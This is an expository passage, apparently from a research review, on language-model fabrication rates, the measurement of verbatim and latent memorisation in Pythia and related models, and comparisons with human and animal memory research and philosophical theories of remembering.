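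The control works best when the invented questions closely resemble the real ones. If a new prompt gets a model to answer questions about obscure real people, the test should also include questions about invented people with similar names. If the model starts answering those as well, the prompt has at least made it more willing to guess, and its answers about the real people need checking.

An invented name may belong to a real person. Lu and colleagues checked theirs against Wikipedia and Wikidata and found 5 possible matches among the 3,000 prompts, though other names could have appeared elsewhere in a model's training data. If unfamiliar names trigger refusals, a model may refuse questions about invented people but still fabricate answers about Karpathy, whose name is familiar. This is probably a more serious problem than accidental matches. A researcher can test for it by asking about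 events after the model's training that involve familiar people, as long as the question doesn't mention a recent date that would itself trigger a refusal.

Of these checks, only looking the answer up in an independent source directly tests whether it is true. A lookup can't show whether the model recalled the answer or guessed it. The reference can be incomplete or out of date, especially for facts that change, such as who runs a company. When Simhi and colleagues inspected 40 supposed errors in *HACK*, one was essentially correct but didn't match the reference exactly.

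The evidence for recall is strongest when the answer is true and hard to guess, the prompt contains no clue to it, and the same prompt does not produce equally confident answers about invented people.

### Fabrication rates in 2026

How often current models fabricate answers depends on the questions and on whether the model can decline to answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports error rates for several commercial models on questions that ask the model to choose between two scientists, one right and one wrong. The table shows the percentage of errors for three of the settings tested. The last column is an average weighted by how often the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which was in 61.3% of the questions.

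| Setting | Wrong scientist more famous | Wrong scientist not more famous | All questions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-high | 8.2 | 13.5 | 10 |
| Claude-low | 17.4 | 34.2 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-low | 34.7 | 41.3 | 37 |

Guessing between two names would be wrong about half the time, so these figures aren't comparable with error rates on open questions. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was more famous, so they weren't simply favouring the more famous name.

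On open questions, whether a model invents an answer depends largely on whether it has learned to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a range of models about people, many of them little known. One group often declined, while another always wrote a confident biography. Kazei found the same contrast in two small models with nearly equal overall accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused only 37% and gave wrong answers to the rest.

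Published rates also depend on what the graders count as an error. One set of rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) doesn't count a wrong but vague answer as a hallucination, while Simhi and colleagues count any answer that doesn't match the reference. Refusals cause similar disagreements. In Brzezinka's study, one AI grader marked about 88% of Gemma-4-12B's explicit refusals as factually correct. On a sample of that model's answers, it marked 37% as correct, while a second grader with the same instructions marked only 20% as correct.

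## Latent memories: training passages that disappear and return

A model sometimes reproduces a long stretch of its training text word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. This matters for privacy and copyright because the text may contain someone's phone number or a page of a novel.

Memorising a passage is different from knowing a fact. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the exact wording, even if the passage is false or states no fact. For example, the model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person could continue the biographies but answer few questions about them.

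Some memorised passages seem to disappear and return. In latent memorisation, a model fails to reproduce a training passage at one point but reproduces it later, or after small random changes to its weights, without seeing the passage again.

### The usual test

To test for verbatim memorisation, researchers usually give a model the opening of a training passage, let it continue with greedy decoding, and compare the result with the original. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 tokens as the opening and requires the next 50 to match exactly.

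A single token can make a model fail this test. In one of their examples, Pythia 12B, an open model whose training text is public, matched the original for 36 tokens, then ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token and diverged from the original. Random sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of them, while unlimited sampling could reproduce up to about 9%. Luck explains little of this, because with 500,000 tries per email, 4.4% of the training emails had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced, compared with 0.3% of emails from outside the training data. So a model may still be able to reproduce a passage that greedy decoding misses, without any change to its weights.

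### Passages that came back

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for passages that a model had seen only once. They used Pythia 1B and Amber 7B because both developers had published the training data in training order, along with many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

A model can continue a simple pattern without memorising it, so the researchers kept only complex passages, those that a standard compression program could not shrink below 80% of their original size. They also used training sets from which the developers had removed duplicates, and repeated part of the analysis without any passage that shared 30 or more tokens in a row with other training text.

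Each test gave the model 32 tokens of context and compared its next 64 tokens with the original. The measure was edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. If each word is one token, "the cat sat on a red mat" is two edits away from "the cat sat on the mat". Edit distance allows for small slips that an exact-match test would count as complete failures.

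The models reproduced very few of the passages. From one checkpoint to the next, the edit distance between a passage and the model's output rose about as often as it fell, and the average showed no clear trend over training. Duan and colleagues take this as a sign that some passages stay in the weights while further training disturbs the output.

The researchers called a passage latent if Pythia's continuation was more than 50 edits from the original at training step 10,000 but fewer than 10 edits away at some point in the next 10,000 steps. They reasoned that if further training acts like random noise on such a passage, adding random noise should also bring it back.

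To test this, they returned to the checkpoint at step 10,000 and added a small random number to every weight. They did this 200 times for each passage and kept the version whose output came closest to the original. The noise recovered the latent passages about as well as training up to step 19,000 had. It did not recover passages the model had seen but never reproduced, or passages it had not yet seen.

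The counting argument that applies to prompts also applies here. Choosing the best of 200 random versions provides at most log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits, about half of what it takes to specify one arbitrary token. The noise therefore cannot have supplied the text, so the model must have either stored the passage or been able to predict most of it from the context.

Duan and colleagues also sampled 200 continuations at each of four temperatures without changing the weights, but this did not reliably recover the latent passages. However, the unchanged model's loss was much lower on these passages than on the others, so someone who already has a passage can check for latent memorisation without adding noise.

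### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

A dormant fact comes out when the prompt or the reasoning trace changes and the weights stay the same, whereas Duan and colleagues' experiment changed the weights with the context held fixed. Their result is closer to that of Palit and colleagues, who edited a fine-tuned model and saw the old facts return. Deliberate training can have a similar effect. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other books could bring back long memorised passages.

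The contrast may partly reflect which methods the researchers tried. Duan and colleagues did not search for a better prompt, so they can't tell whether the latent passages needed a change in the weights or just a different context.

An invented example shows how the two could be confused. Suppose the correct continuation of a prompt is 64 tokens long. The model gives the correct first token a probability of 0.1 and one wrong token 0.9, but it gives each later correct token 0.9 once the text before it is right. Greedy decoding gets the first token wrong. Sampling at temperature 1 produces the exact passage with probability 0.1 × 0.9^63, or about 0.00013, so 200 samples would include it only about 3% of the time. If noise in the weights changed the order of the first two candidates, greedy decoding would produce all 64 tokens. Adding the first correct token to the prompt would do the same,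 with no change to the weights.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would find this passage in about two thirds of such experiments, assuming each later position also has only one wrong candidate. Duan and colleagues tried several temperatures, so near misses like this probably don't explain all their results. Researchers could calculate a passage's probability directly instead of drawing more samples. Hayes and colleagues do this by running the original text through the model once.

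There is good evidence that small changes to a prompt can decide whether a passage appears. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) gave Pythia 6.9B altered versions of the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The model still completed the sentence correctly when "number four" was changed to "number ten", but wrote something else when "proud" was changed to "glad".

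Huang and colleagues found a larger effect in models that had apparently forgotten a passage. They trained GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, with several unlearning methods, which are meant to remove specific text from a model. They tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. For two of the methods, the share of passages that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the best altered one. Some altered prompts included up to 20 more tokens of the passage, which makes the task easier, but others only replaced a word with a similar one. So a model that fails to reproduce a passage from one prompt can reproduce it from another without any change to its weights, at least after this kind of training.

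### Memory or prediction

Huang and colleagues doubt that models memorise passages from a single exposure, and call most apparent cases an illusion. They collected passages that Pythia 6.9B could reproduce for at least 32 tokens. About 94% of these contained text that occurred at least once in every five million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole training set. They inspected the rarer passages by hand and sorted them into four groups.

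| Type of text | Share of the rare passages (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54 | Program code that reuses names from the prompt |
| Variant of common text | 21 | A Bible verse in unusual formatting |
| Continuing pattern | 17 | Rows of numbers in order |
| Combination of common parts | 8 | Medical abbreviations with their full names |

In many of these cases, a checkpoint saved before the model saw the passage could already produce it or something very close. The model may well have memorised the Bible verse from many copies that a search for exact matches would miss.

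Duan and colleagues' filters would let some of this text through. Compression detects repetition only within a passage, so a legal notice that appears on thousands of websites looks as complex as a unique paragraph. A search for 30 identical tokens in a row also misses copies that differ every few words.

Two passages that Duan and colleagues print as examples illustrate the problem. One is an automatic chat message in Spanish that directs people to the Spanish-language help channels for Ubuntu, an operating system. The other is a disclaimer from a blog, which advises readers to verify product claims with the manufacturer. Both read like boilerplate that probably appears elsewhere with small changes. At later checkpoints, the model gets the general part of the disclaimer almost right but not the next sentence, which names the blog. At one checkpoint it writes that the blog has no connection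 with the Coca-Cola Company. A model that had memorised this particular page should have done better on that sentence. (Neither example moves from more than 50 edits to fewer than 10, so the passages in the noise experiment may be more convincing.)

The steady average distance is also ambiguous. If a model can predict a passage because it resembles many others, its success should vary between checkpoints without fading, since training keeps supplying similar text. A real memory of one exposure would be more likely to fade. Low loss doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because predictable text has low loss whether or not the model has trained on it.

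Huang and colleagues also tested how much a model memorises from seeing a passage once. For each of 16 new passages, they took Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B partway through training, inserted the passage into the next batch of training text, and continued for 200 steps. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9B model reproduced at most about 12 tokens in a row on average, and only about 5 when the researchers had shuffled the words. Larger batches gave weaker memorisation, and Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per batch. They also set the learning rate about twice as high as in the original training, which should have made memorisation easier.

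The model reproduced passages best 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, so they did become easier to produce without a second exposure. Huang and colleagues attribute this delay to momentum, which carries part of each training adjustment into later steps. The effect of momentum would have faded long before most of the passages in the other study returned.

This experiment is strong evidence that models rarely memorise an ordinary passage after seeing it once, but weak evidence that they never do. Duan and colleagues searched a very large body of text for rare exceptions, and a sample of 16 would probably contain none. The test also lasted only 200 steps, so it would have missed a passage that surfaces only after several thousand.

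A model can predict part of a memorised passage without ever having seen it. Huang and colleagues trained pairs of small models on almost identical data, but repeatedly inserted certain passages into the data for only one model in each pair. The model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had apparently memorised. Duan and colleagues require far more than this to count a passage as memorised: fewer than 10 edits in 64 tokens, which means that at least 85% of the original tokens survive. If the latent passages in Duan and colleagues' study are just predictable text, they must be much more predictable than the typical passage that Huang and colleagues inserted.

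### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose terms for these cases in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. They examined every passage for which a Pythia model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

- Recitation: the training data contains at least six copies of the continuation.
- Reconstruction: the text follows a repeating or counting pattern.
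- Recollection: the text is neither heavily duplicated nor an obvious pattern.

Recitation accounts for most memorised passages at every model size. Recollection's share rose from 4.5% in the 70M model to 11.3% in the 12B model, the fastest growth of the three categories. That share also grew during most of the 12B model's training, so repeated exposure to heavily duplicated text can't explain all of the growth in memorisation.

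If Duan and colleagues are right, latent passages belong to recollection. Huang and colleagues would class many of them as reconstruction, or as recitation because they are variants of common text. The category boundaries can't be used to choose between these views, because recollection contains whatever the rules for the other two categories miss. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that their recollected code mostly follows templates too complicated for their pattern detector, and that the recollected prose is often legal or religious text. They suggest that the model has memorised slight differences between versions, such as two translations of the same verse.

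A more recent method tries to measure predictability directly. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, point out that a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because the name is so common. For an opening p and a continuation s, they calculate

P(s | p) / P(s),

where P(s) is the average probability of the same continuation after thousands of random openings from the training data. They count a passage as memorised only if the model is reasonably likely to produce it and this ratio is high. When they applied this to 1,000 passages, each of which occurs only once in the training data, about 40% turned out to be common text.

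The ratio excludes continuations that are likely after almost any opening, but it can fail to exclude text that is predictable only from its own opening. A row of numbers that continues a count is very likely after the earlier rows and very unlikely after a random opening, so it gets a high ratio even if the model has never seen it. One of the highest-scoring passages that Tiwari and colleagues print looks like a line from a data file, and its continuation, "South Atlantic Sea Zone", partly repeats the opening. Templates, the largest group that Huang and colleagues found, could therefore still be mistaken for memories.

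### What would settle the dispute

The table compares the search for latent passages with the experiment in which Huang and colleagues inserted new ones.

| | Duan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | Complex training text, apparently seen once | 16 new passages, inserted once |
| Prompt | 32 tokens of context | Any 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens in a row from the passage |
| Measure | Edit distance over 64 tokens | Longest exact match |
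| Period | Tens of thousands of training steps | 200 training steps |
| Comparison | Unseen passages, and seen passages that never appeared | The same passages with their words shuffled |

Neither study includes a comparison with text that the model has never seen but could come to predict. Duan and colleagues included unseen passages, but most unseen text is hard to predict, whereas they chose the latent passages because the model later came close to reproducing them.

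Researchers could distinguish memory from prediction without any new training, because they know when Pythia saw each passage. They could take passages that the model first saw after step 20,000 and apply the same rule, looking for continuations more than 50 edits away at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 away by step 20,000. Any matches could not be memories, because the model would not yet have seen those passages. If matches were about as common as the latent passages, prediction would explain the effect. If they were much rarer, researchers could use the difference to estimate how many of the latent passages are real memories.

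Models trained with and without particular passages would give an even clearer answer. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built such models. They randomly chose which texts to insert into the training data and how often, from never to 256 times, and trained matching models on the same data without the insertions. Because the choice was random, predictable passages are about equally common in the groups inserted different numbers of times. Researchers could add noise to both kinds of model and see whether this recovers more passages from the group inserted once than from the group never inserted.

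The results from Hubble partly support each side. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model showed no memory of them at the end of training, even though some had appeared many times. This is hard to reconcile with lasting memories of a single exposure, unless they are rare or the tests missed them. But a single copy of a test question in the training data was enough to raise accuracy on several benchmarks, so a model can retain something from one exposure.

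Verbatim tests can also miss such traces. For Wikipedia passages in one of the larger models, four copies in the training data measurably lowered the loss, but the verbatim test showed no clear effect until there were 16. Because the insertions were random, the lower loss must come from exposure and not from the passages being easy to predict.

Any passages that remain after these controls would still need to be tested by searching over prompts with the weights fixed. If a longer or slightly different opening brought out a passage at step 10,000, the passage would have been dormant in much the same way as a fact that the model gives only when asked a better question. If no prompt could recover the passage but adding noise to the weights could, recovering it would require changing the weights.

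## How bringing out a fact differs from remembering

Bringing out a dormant fact is like a person recalling, after a hint, something they had learned but couldn't recall before. In both cases, a cue that doesn't contain the answer can help retrieve it. It is much less like remembering an event. To remember a conversation, a person must have been there and kept something from it. A model has usually learned a fact from many texts and doesn't recall reading any of them.

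### Words that needed a cue

Psychologists call information available if it is in a person's memory, and accessible if the person can retrieve it at a given moment. Koriat (2000) gives the example of an acquaintance's name, which someone may fail to retrieve but recall later or recognise among other names.

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested the distinction on 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard a list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. Before each word, pair or group of four, they heard the name of its category, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". They then wrote down all the words they could remember. Half the students in each class got only blank lines, and the other half also got the category names. Nobody knew beforehand which test they would get, so both groups should have stored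 about the same amount.

Students given the category names recalled more words from each of the nine lists, although for one of the shortest lists the difference could have been due to chance. The gap was widest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students recalled about 35 words with the category names and about 16 without. When the students who hadn't been given the category names received them for a second test, they recalled more words than before, but still fewer than the other group.

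A category name also makes guessing easier. Tulving and Pearlstone used earlier surveys, in which people had named examples of each category, to estimate how much guessing could add. The words on the lists came up about 6.5% of the time, so one guess for each of the 48 categories would add only three or four correct words, far fewer than the gap of nearly 20. But people did make more mistakes when given the names. For 24 words in groups of four, the average number of correct words rose from 13.4 to 15.1, while the number of wrong words from the right categories rose from 1.2 to 2.6.

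Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment is close to a test for dormant facts, since everyone learned the words in the same way and only the cue changed. They preferred cues to recognition tests because a recognition test shows the person the word itself. The probes in *Inside-Out* have the same drawback, since they are given the answer they score.

People's access to a memory also varies when the cue stays the same. Koriat describes a 1967 experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list of words and took three recall tests in a row. They recalled only about half of the words on all three tests. In a model, this variation comes only from sampling.

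### Fear memories in amnesic mice

Researchers can rarely check whether a memory that a person can't recall still exists. In mice, they can sometimes reactivate the cells that took part in the learning. For *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (2015), Ryan and colleagues engineered mice so that cells active during an experience would produce a light-sensitive protein. They tagged cells this way in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, while shocking the mice in a particular chamber. Immediately afterwards, they injected some mice with saline and others with anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production and disrupts new memories.

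The next day, the drugged mice froze much less than the others when they returned to the chamber, so they seemed to have forgotten the shocks. The day after, the researchers put the mice in a different chamber. Neither group froze there until the researchers shone blue light on the tagged cells, and then both froze to a similar extent. On the third day, back in the first chamber, the drugged mice again froze less than the others, so the chamber still triggered their fear response only weakly, even though the light had brought it out the day before.

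The light did not make mice freeze if they had never received shocks, though these control groups had only four animals each. It also did not make mice freeze if the researchers had disrupted their learning by interfering with another part of the hippocampus during the shocks. So the freezing was probably not just a reaction to the light.

In the drugged mice, the tagged cells lacked the stronger synapses seen in the other group, but they were still more likely to connect to tagged cells than to untagged ones in the next region of the hippocampus. Ryan and colleagues propose that this pattern of connections stores the memory, while stronger synapses help ordinary cues trigger recall. That would give the distinction between available and accessible information a physical basis.

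The closest experiment on a language model is in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, where replacing one internal state restored recall. Both interventions changed activity but not the stored connections. However, the change to the model could not have contained the answers, whereas the light acted on the cells that had been active in the chamber. The light may therefore have supplied the part of the memory that identified the chamber, while the mouse's brain supplied the link to fear.

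Later work extends the result to other kinds of forgetting. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), mice received shocks at 17 days old and forgot them naturally. Shining light on the tagged cells made the mice freeze at 63 days. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* (2026) reports a longer-lasting recovery. Two days after light stimulation, with no further treatment, mice explored an apparently forgotten mouse no more than they explored a cagemate, which suggests they recognised it.

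The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) notes that the same technique can produce false memories. Ryan and colleagues reactivated the cells encoding a harmless chamber while shocking mice elsewhere, and the mice later froze in the harmless chamber. This worked even in drugged mice that had seemed to forget that chamber. A fear response after stimulation can therefore come from linking events that never happened together.

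### Recalling a word that was not on the list

Even without brain stimulation, people recall things that never happened. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people study lists of 12 words that all related to a word not on the list. One list included "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep". In an immediate recall test, people produced the missing word 40% of the time, and they later identified it with high confidence as a word they had studied.

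These errors resemble a model's claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, since both come from a strong association. But the people in the experiment were wrong about what had been on the list, even though they correctly associated sleep with beds and rest. When a model gets a fact wrong, its mistake is usually about the world rather than about an occasion in its past.

### The causal theory of remembering

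If people can confidently recall things that never happened, confidence can't be what makes something a memory. The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed in *Remembering* (1966) that it depends on how the recall came about. On their account, which Sutton and Windhorst (2009) discuss in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, someone remembers an event only if:

1. The person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy.
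2. The person experienced the event.
3. The experience left a state in the person, called a trace, and that trace helps to produce the present representation.

The third condition excludes lucky matches. Suppose someone completely forgets an event and later, by coincidence, receives an implanted "memory" that matches it exactly. The first two conditions hold, but the person isn't remembering, because the original experience plays no part in the recall. The trace needs only as many features as there are details the person can accurately recall, so it doesn't have to be a complete copy of the experience.

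A person can also remember something without knowing that it is a memory. Martin and Deutscher imagine a painter who paints a seemingly imaginary scene that exactly matches one the painter saw as a child. They count this as remembering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on memory reports an objection from Dorothea Debus, who argues that people must be disposed to take a memory into account when judging what happened in the past, which the painter is not. One reply is that the painter does remember, but without the usual awareness of reliving a past event. If the painter counts, then a model's failure to show any sign of recognising a passage doesn't by itself rule out memory.

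Martin and Deutscher also limit how much a prompt can contribute. In one example, Kent tells Gray about an accident and later loses all memory of it. Gray then tells Kent what happened, and Kent can describe the accident again. Kent's experience caused this description by way of Gray, but Kent is only repeating what Gray said. In another example, a student burns formulae from a chemistry book into one palm and reads them by touch in an exam. The information never left the student's body, but the student remembers only the marks, not the book.

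Deutscher later considered a version in which Gray's story makes the accident start to come back to Kent, so that he can go beyond what Gray said. Researchers can test models in a similar way. If a prompt contains part of an answer, they can ask for related details that the prompt leaves out. They need to check those details, since a model can invent them.

### Remembering as reliable construction

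Memories often contain more than the original experience. People who have seen part of a scene tend to remember portions outside their view. Sutton and Windhorst, who are broadly sympathetic to the causal theory, think such additions challenge it. They describe a witness who sees a green car crash in poor light and remembers it as blue. Someone tells the witness that the car was green, and the witness later remembers it as green. The second memory is more accurate, but the causal theory wouldn't count that detail as remembered, because it came from someone else.

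The philosopher Kourken Michaelian goes further and drops the requirement for a trace of the event. He reasons that if a memory can contain some details that don't come from the original experience, it is hard to say how many are too many. On his view, the simulation theory, remembering is imagining an event from one's past, using a system that reliably gets such events right. The system draws on traces of past experiences, which need not include the event itself.

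Sarah Robins objects that this makes it hard to separate memories from errors, since the same process produces both. Michaelian answers by combining reliability with accuracy:

| | Accurate result | Inaccurate result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable process | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Unreliable process | Accurate confabulation | Confabulation |

Debus defends a sharper divide, arguing that a remembered event can be part of what a person has in mind because the person was once in contact with it, while an imagined future event cannot. Michaelian replies that this argument already assumes the causal theory.

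The causal theory also faces a problem that applies directly to neural networks. Many researchers think the brain stores traces in overlapping form, with each experience slightly adjusting connections that other experiences also use. A language model's weights are shared in much the same way. Robins argues that if traces overlap, nothing identifies one particular event as the one remembered. A possible reply is that recalling an event still produces a distinct pattern of activity, even if the stored information is spread across shared connections.

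Whichever theory is right about people, only the causal theory helps to identify dormant facts. A model might reliably infer a chemist's country of birth from the chemist's home town, and the simulation theory gives no reason to rank that answer below one the model learned directly. The difference may not matter to a user who only wants the right country, but whether the fact was already in the model depends on the answer's causal history.

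### Four kinds of answer

The table applies Martin and Deutscher's conditions to four kinds of output from a language model.

| Output | Accurate? | Did the model meet it before? | Is a trace of it at work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact learned from many texts | Yes | Only through descriptions | Yes, but from many texts together |
| Memorised passage | Yes | Yes, in training | Yes, unless the model is predicting common text |
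| Document fetched into the prompt | If the document is | Possibly | Not if the model only repeats the document |
| Fabricated detail | Only by luck | No | No, though traces of related things may be |

The memorised passage comes closest to meeting all three conditions. It is like a poem that someone can recite without remembering when they learned it.

A fact learned from many texts fails the second condition if the thing remembered is the event itself. For example, a model can say where Oasis played its first gig without having been there. Similarly, Sutton and Windhorst describe a person who knows from family stories that a bee stung them at 18 months but can't remember the sting. In ordinary English, though, this person does remember that it happened. Philosophers who defend the epistemic theory hold that to remember something is to have known it continuously since first learning it.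 On that view, a model could remember a dormant fact, if it can know facts at all.

The fetched document usually puts the model in the position of Kent or the student. But Martin and Deutscher allow traces outside the body. They imagine creatures who carry metal boxes and can remember nothing without them. While connected to the boxes, the creatures remember directly, as people do with their brains, rather than by consulting them. A document store might count as such a trace if it held records of the model's own past and worked in this way. Most search tools don't, since they fetch text for the model to read, which it may never have seen before.

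A fabricated detail that turns out to be true still fails the causal test. Michaelian could call it accurate confabulation, because an unreliable process produced it. But reliability depends on which questions are used to measure it. A model may be right about most famous athletes and wrong about most obscure ones, with the same weights and the same form of prompt.

### Putting the original experience back in context

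Psychologists also use "latent" for learning that is of no use at the time but helps later. In early experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored food and water in a maze. When they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right places. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems mostly lack this ability. Its example is a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" and on the question "Who did Plato teach?"

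| Question | Sentence in the prompt? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Yes | Correct |
| Who did Plato teach? | No | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Yes | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | No | Wrong |

The last row is the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues see it as one case of a wider problem, in which training makes information available for the task being trained but not for other tasks where that information could be useful.

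They tested this on small models they trained from scratch. In one experiment, the models learned 4,096 codebooks, each matching 40 input symbols with output symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an encoding exercise. The models could recite the definitions, and could use the missing pairs if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, they got almost none of those pairs right.

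Lampinen and colleagues then added relevant training documents, mixed with irrelevant ones, to the models' context during both training and testing. This largely solved the codebook and reversal tasks, while irrelevant documents alone did not help substantially. The models also had to learn how to use the documents. When no single training document showed the skill, for example by stating a relation in both directions, accuracy was only about 12% for reversals and 6% for codebooks. In a maze task modelled on the rat experiments, retrieval helped agents find objects they had passed but never had to reach, though they still failed often.

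In these experiments, the retrieved text contains the answer. A prompt that includes "Plato taught Aristotle" supplies the name of Aristotle's teacher, even though the model saw the same sentence in training. The experiments therefore don't show that the models could produce the reverse answer from their weights. The codebook models, however, could already recite the definitions. If such a model wrote out the definition in its context before starting to encode, it would be supplying the information itself. Factual priming may work in a similar way.

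Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus plays a comparable role in animals, bringing back a particular experience so that the animal can use it for a new purpose. Damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some studies but not in others. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues also leave out a hard part of remembering, because they always supplied a relevant document, whereas a person has to find the right memory without that help.

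### How far the analogy goes

The table compares dormant facts and latent memorisation with human latent memory, which here means anything a person has kept in memory but can't currently recall.

| | Dormant fact | Latent memorisation | Human latent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is stored | A fact, often from many texts | The wording of a passage | A fact, or parts of an experience |
| What brings it back | A new prompt, reasoning or further training | Training on other text, or small changes to the weights | A cue or another attempt; in mice, stimulating cells |
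| What shows it was there | A correct, hard-to-guess answer that the prompt didn't supply | A close match to text the model couldn't have predicted | More correct recall than guessing or the cue could explain |
| How it goes wrong | The model invents the answer or takes it from the prompt | Common text looks like a memory | The person recalls something that didn't happen, or repeats someone else's account |

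The strongest point in favour of the analogy is that what both people and models can answer depends heavily on cues. In both, a failure to answer is poor evidence that nothing is stored, and a researcher has to rule out guessing before attributing a correct answer to memory.

Some patterns of learning and forgetting are also similar in models and people. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained 19 models on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their earlier training data. After one exposure, almost all the models were very good at "recognising" the sentences, meaning they had a lower loss on a studied sentence than on a new one. They did better than people had in a similar experiment from 1967. Recall was harder, as it is for people. Most models needed three exposures before they could produce the second half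 of nearly every sentence when given the first half.

Orhan then trained one of the models on news articles. Its recall of the original sentences fell sharply over the first 10 updates and more slowly after that, and it still recalled a few sentences after 100,000 updates. People's long-term memory declines along a similar curve. But Orhan chose the training settings that gave the best memory performance, and two very different systems could produce curves of the same shape. The people in the 1967 experiment also had to judge whether they had seen a sentence before, and a lower loss is not such a judgement.

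Latent memorisation fits the analogy less well. If a passage comes back only after the weights change, the change is more like altering a person's brain than giving them a hint. The mouse experiments don't make the analogy fit better, because the light activated existing cells without needing to restore their weakened synapses.

Remembering can also change a memory. In another experiment, Ryan and colleagues returned mice to the chamber a day or two after the shocks, which reactivated the memory, and then injected anisomycin. The mice froze less the next day, so recalling the shocks seems to have made the memory vulnerable again. Answering a question doesn't change a language model in this way, because its weights stay the same.
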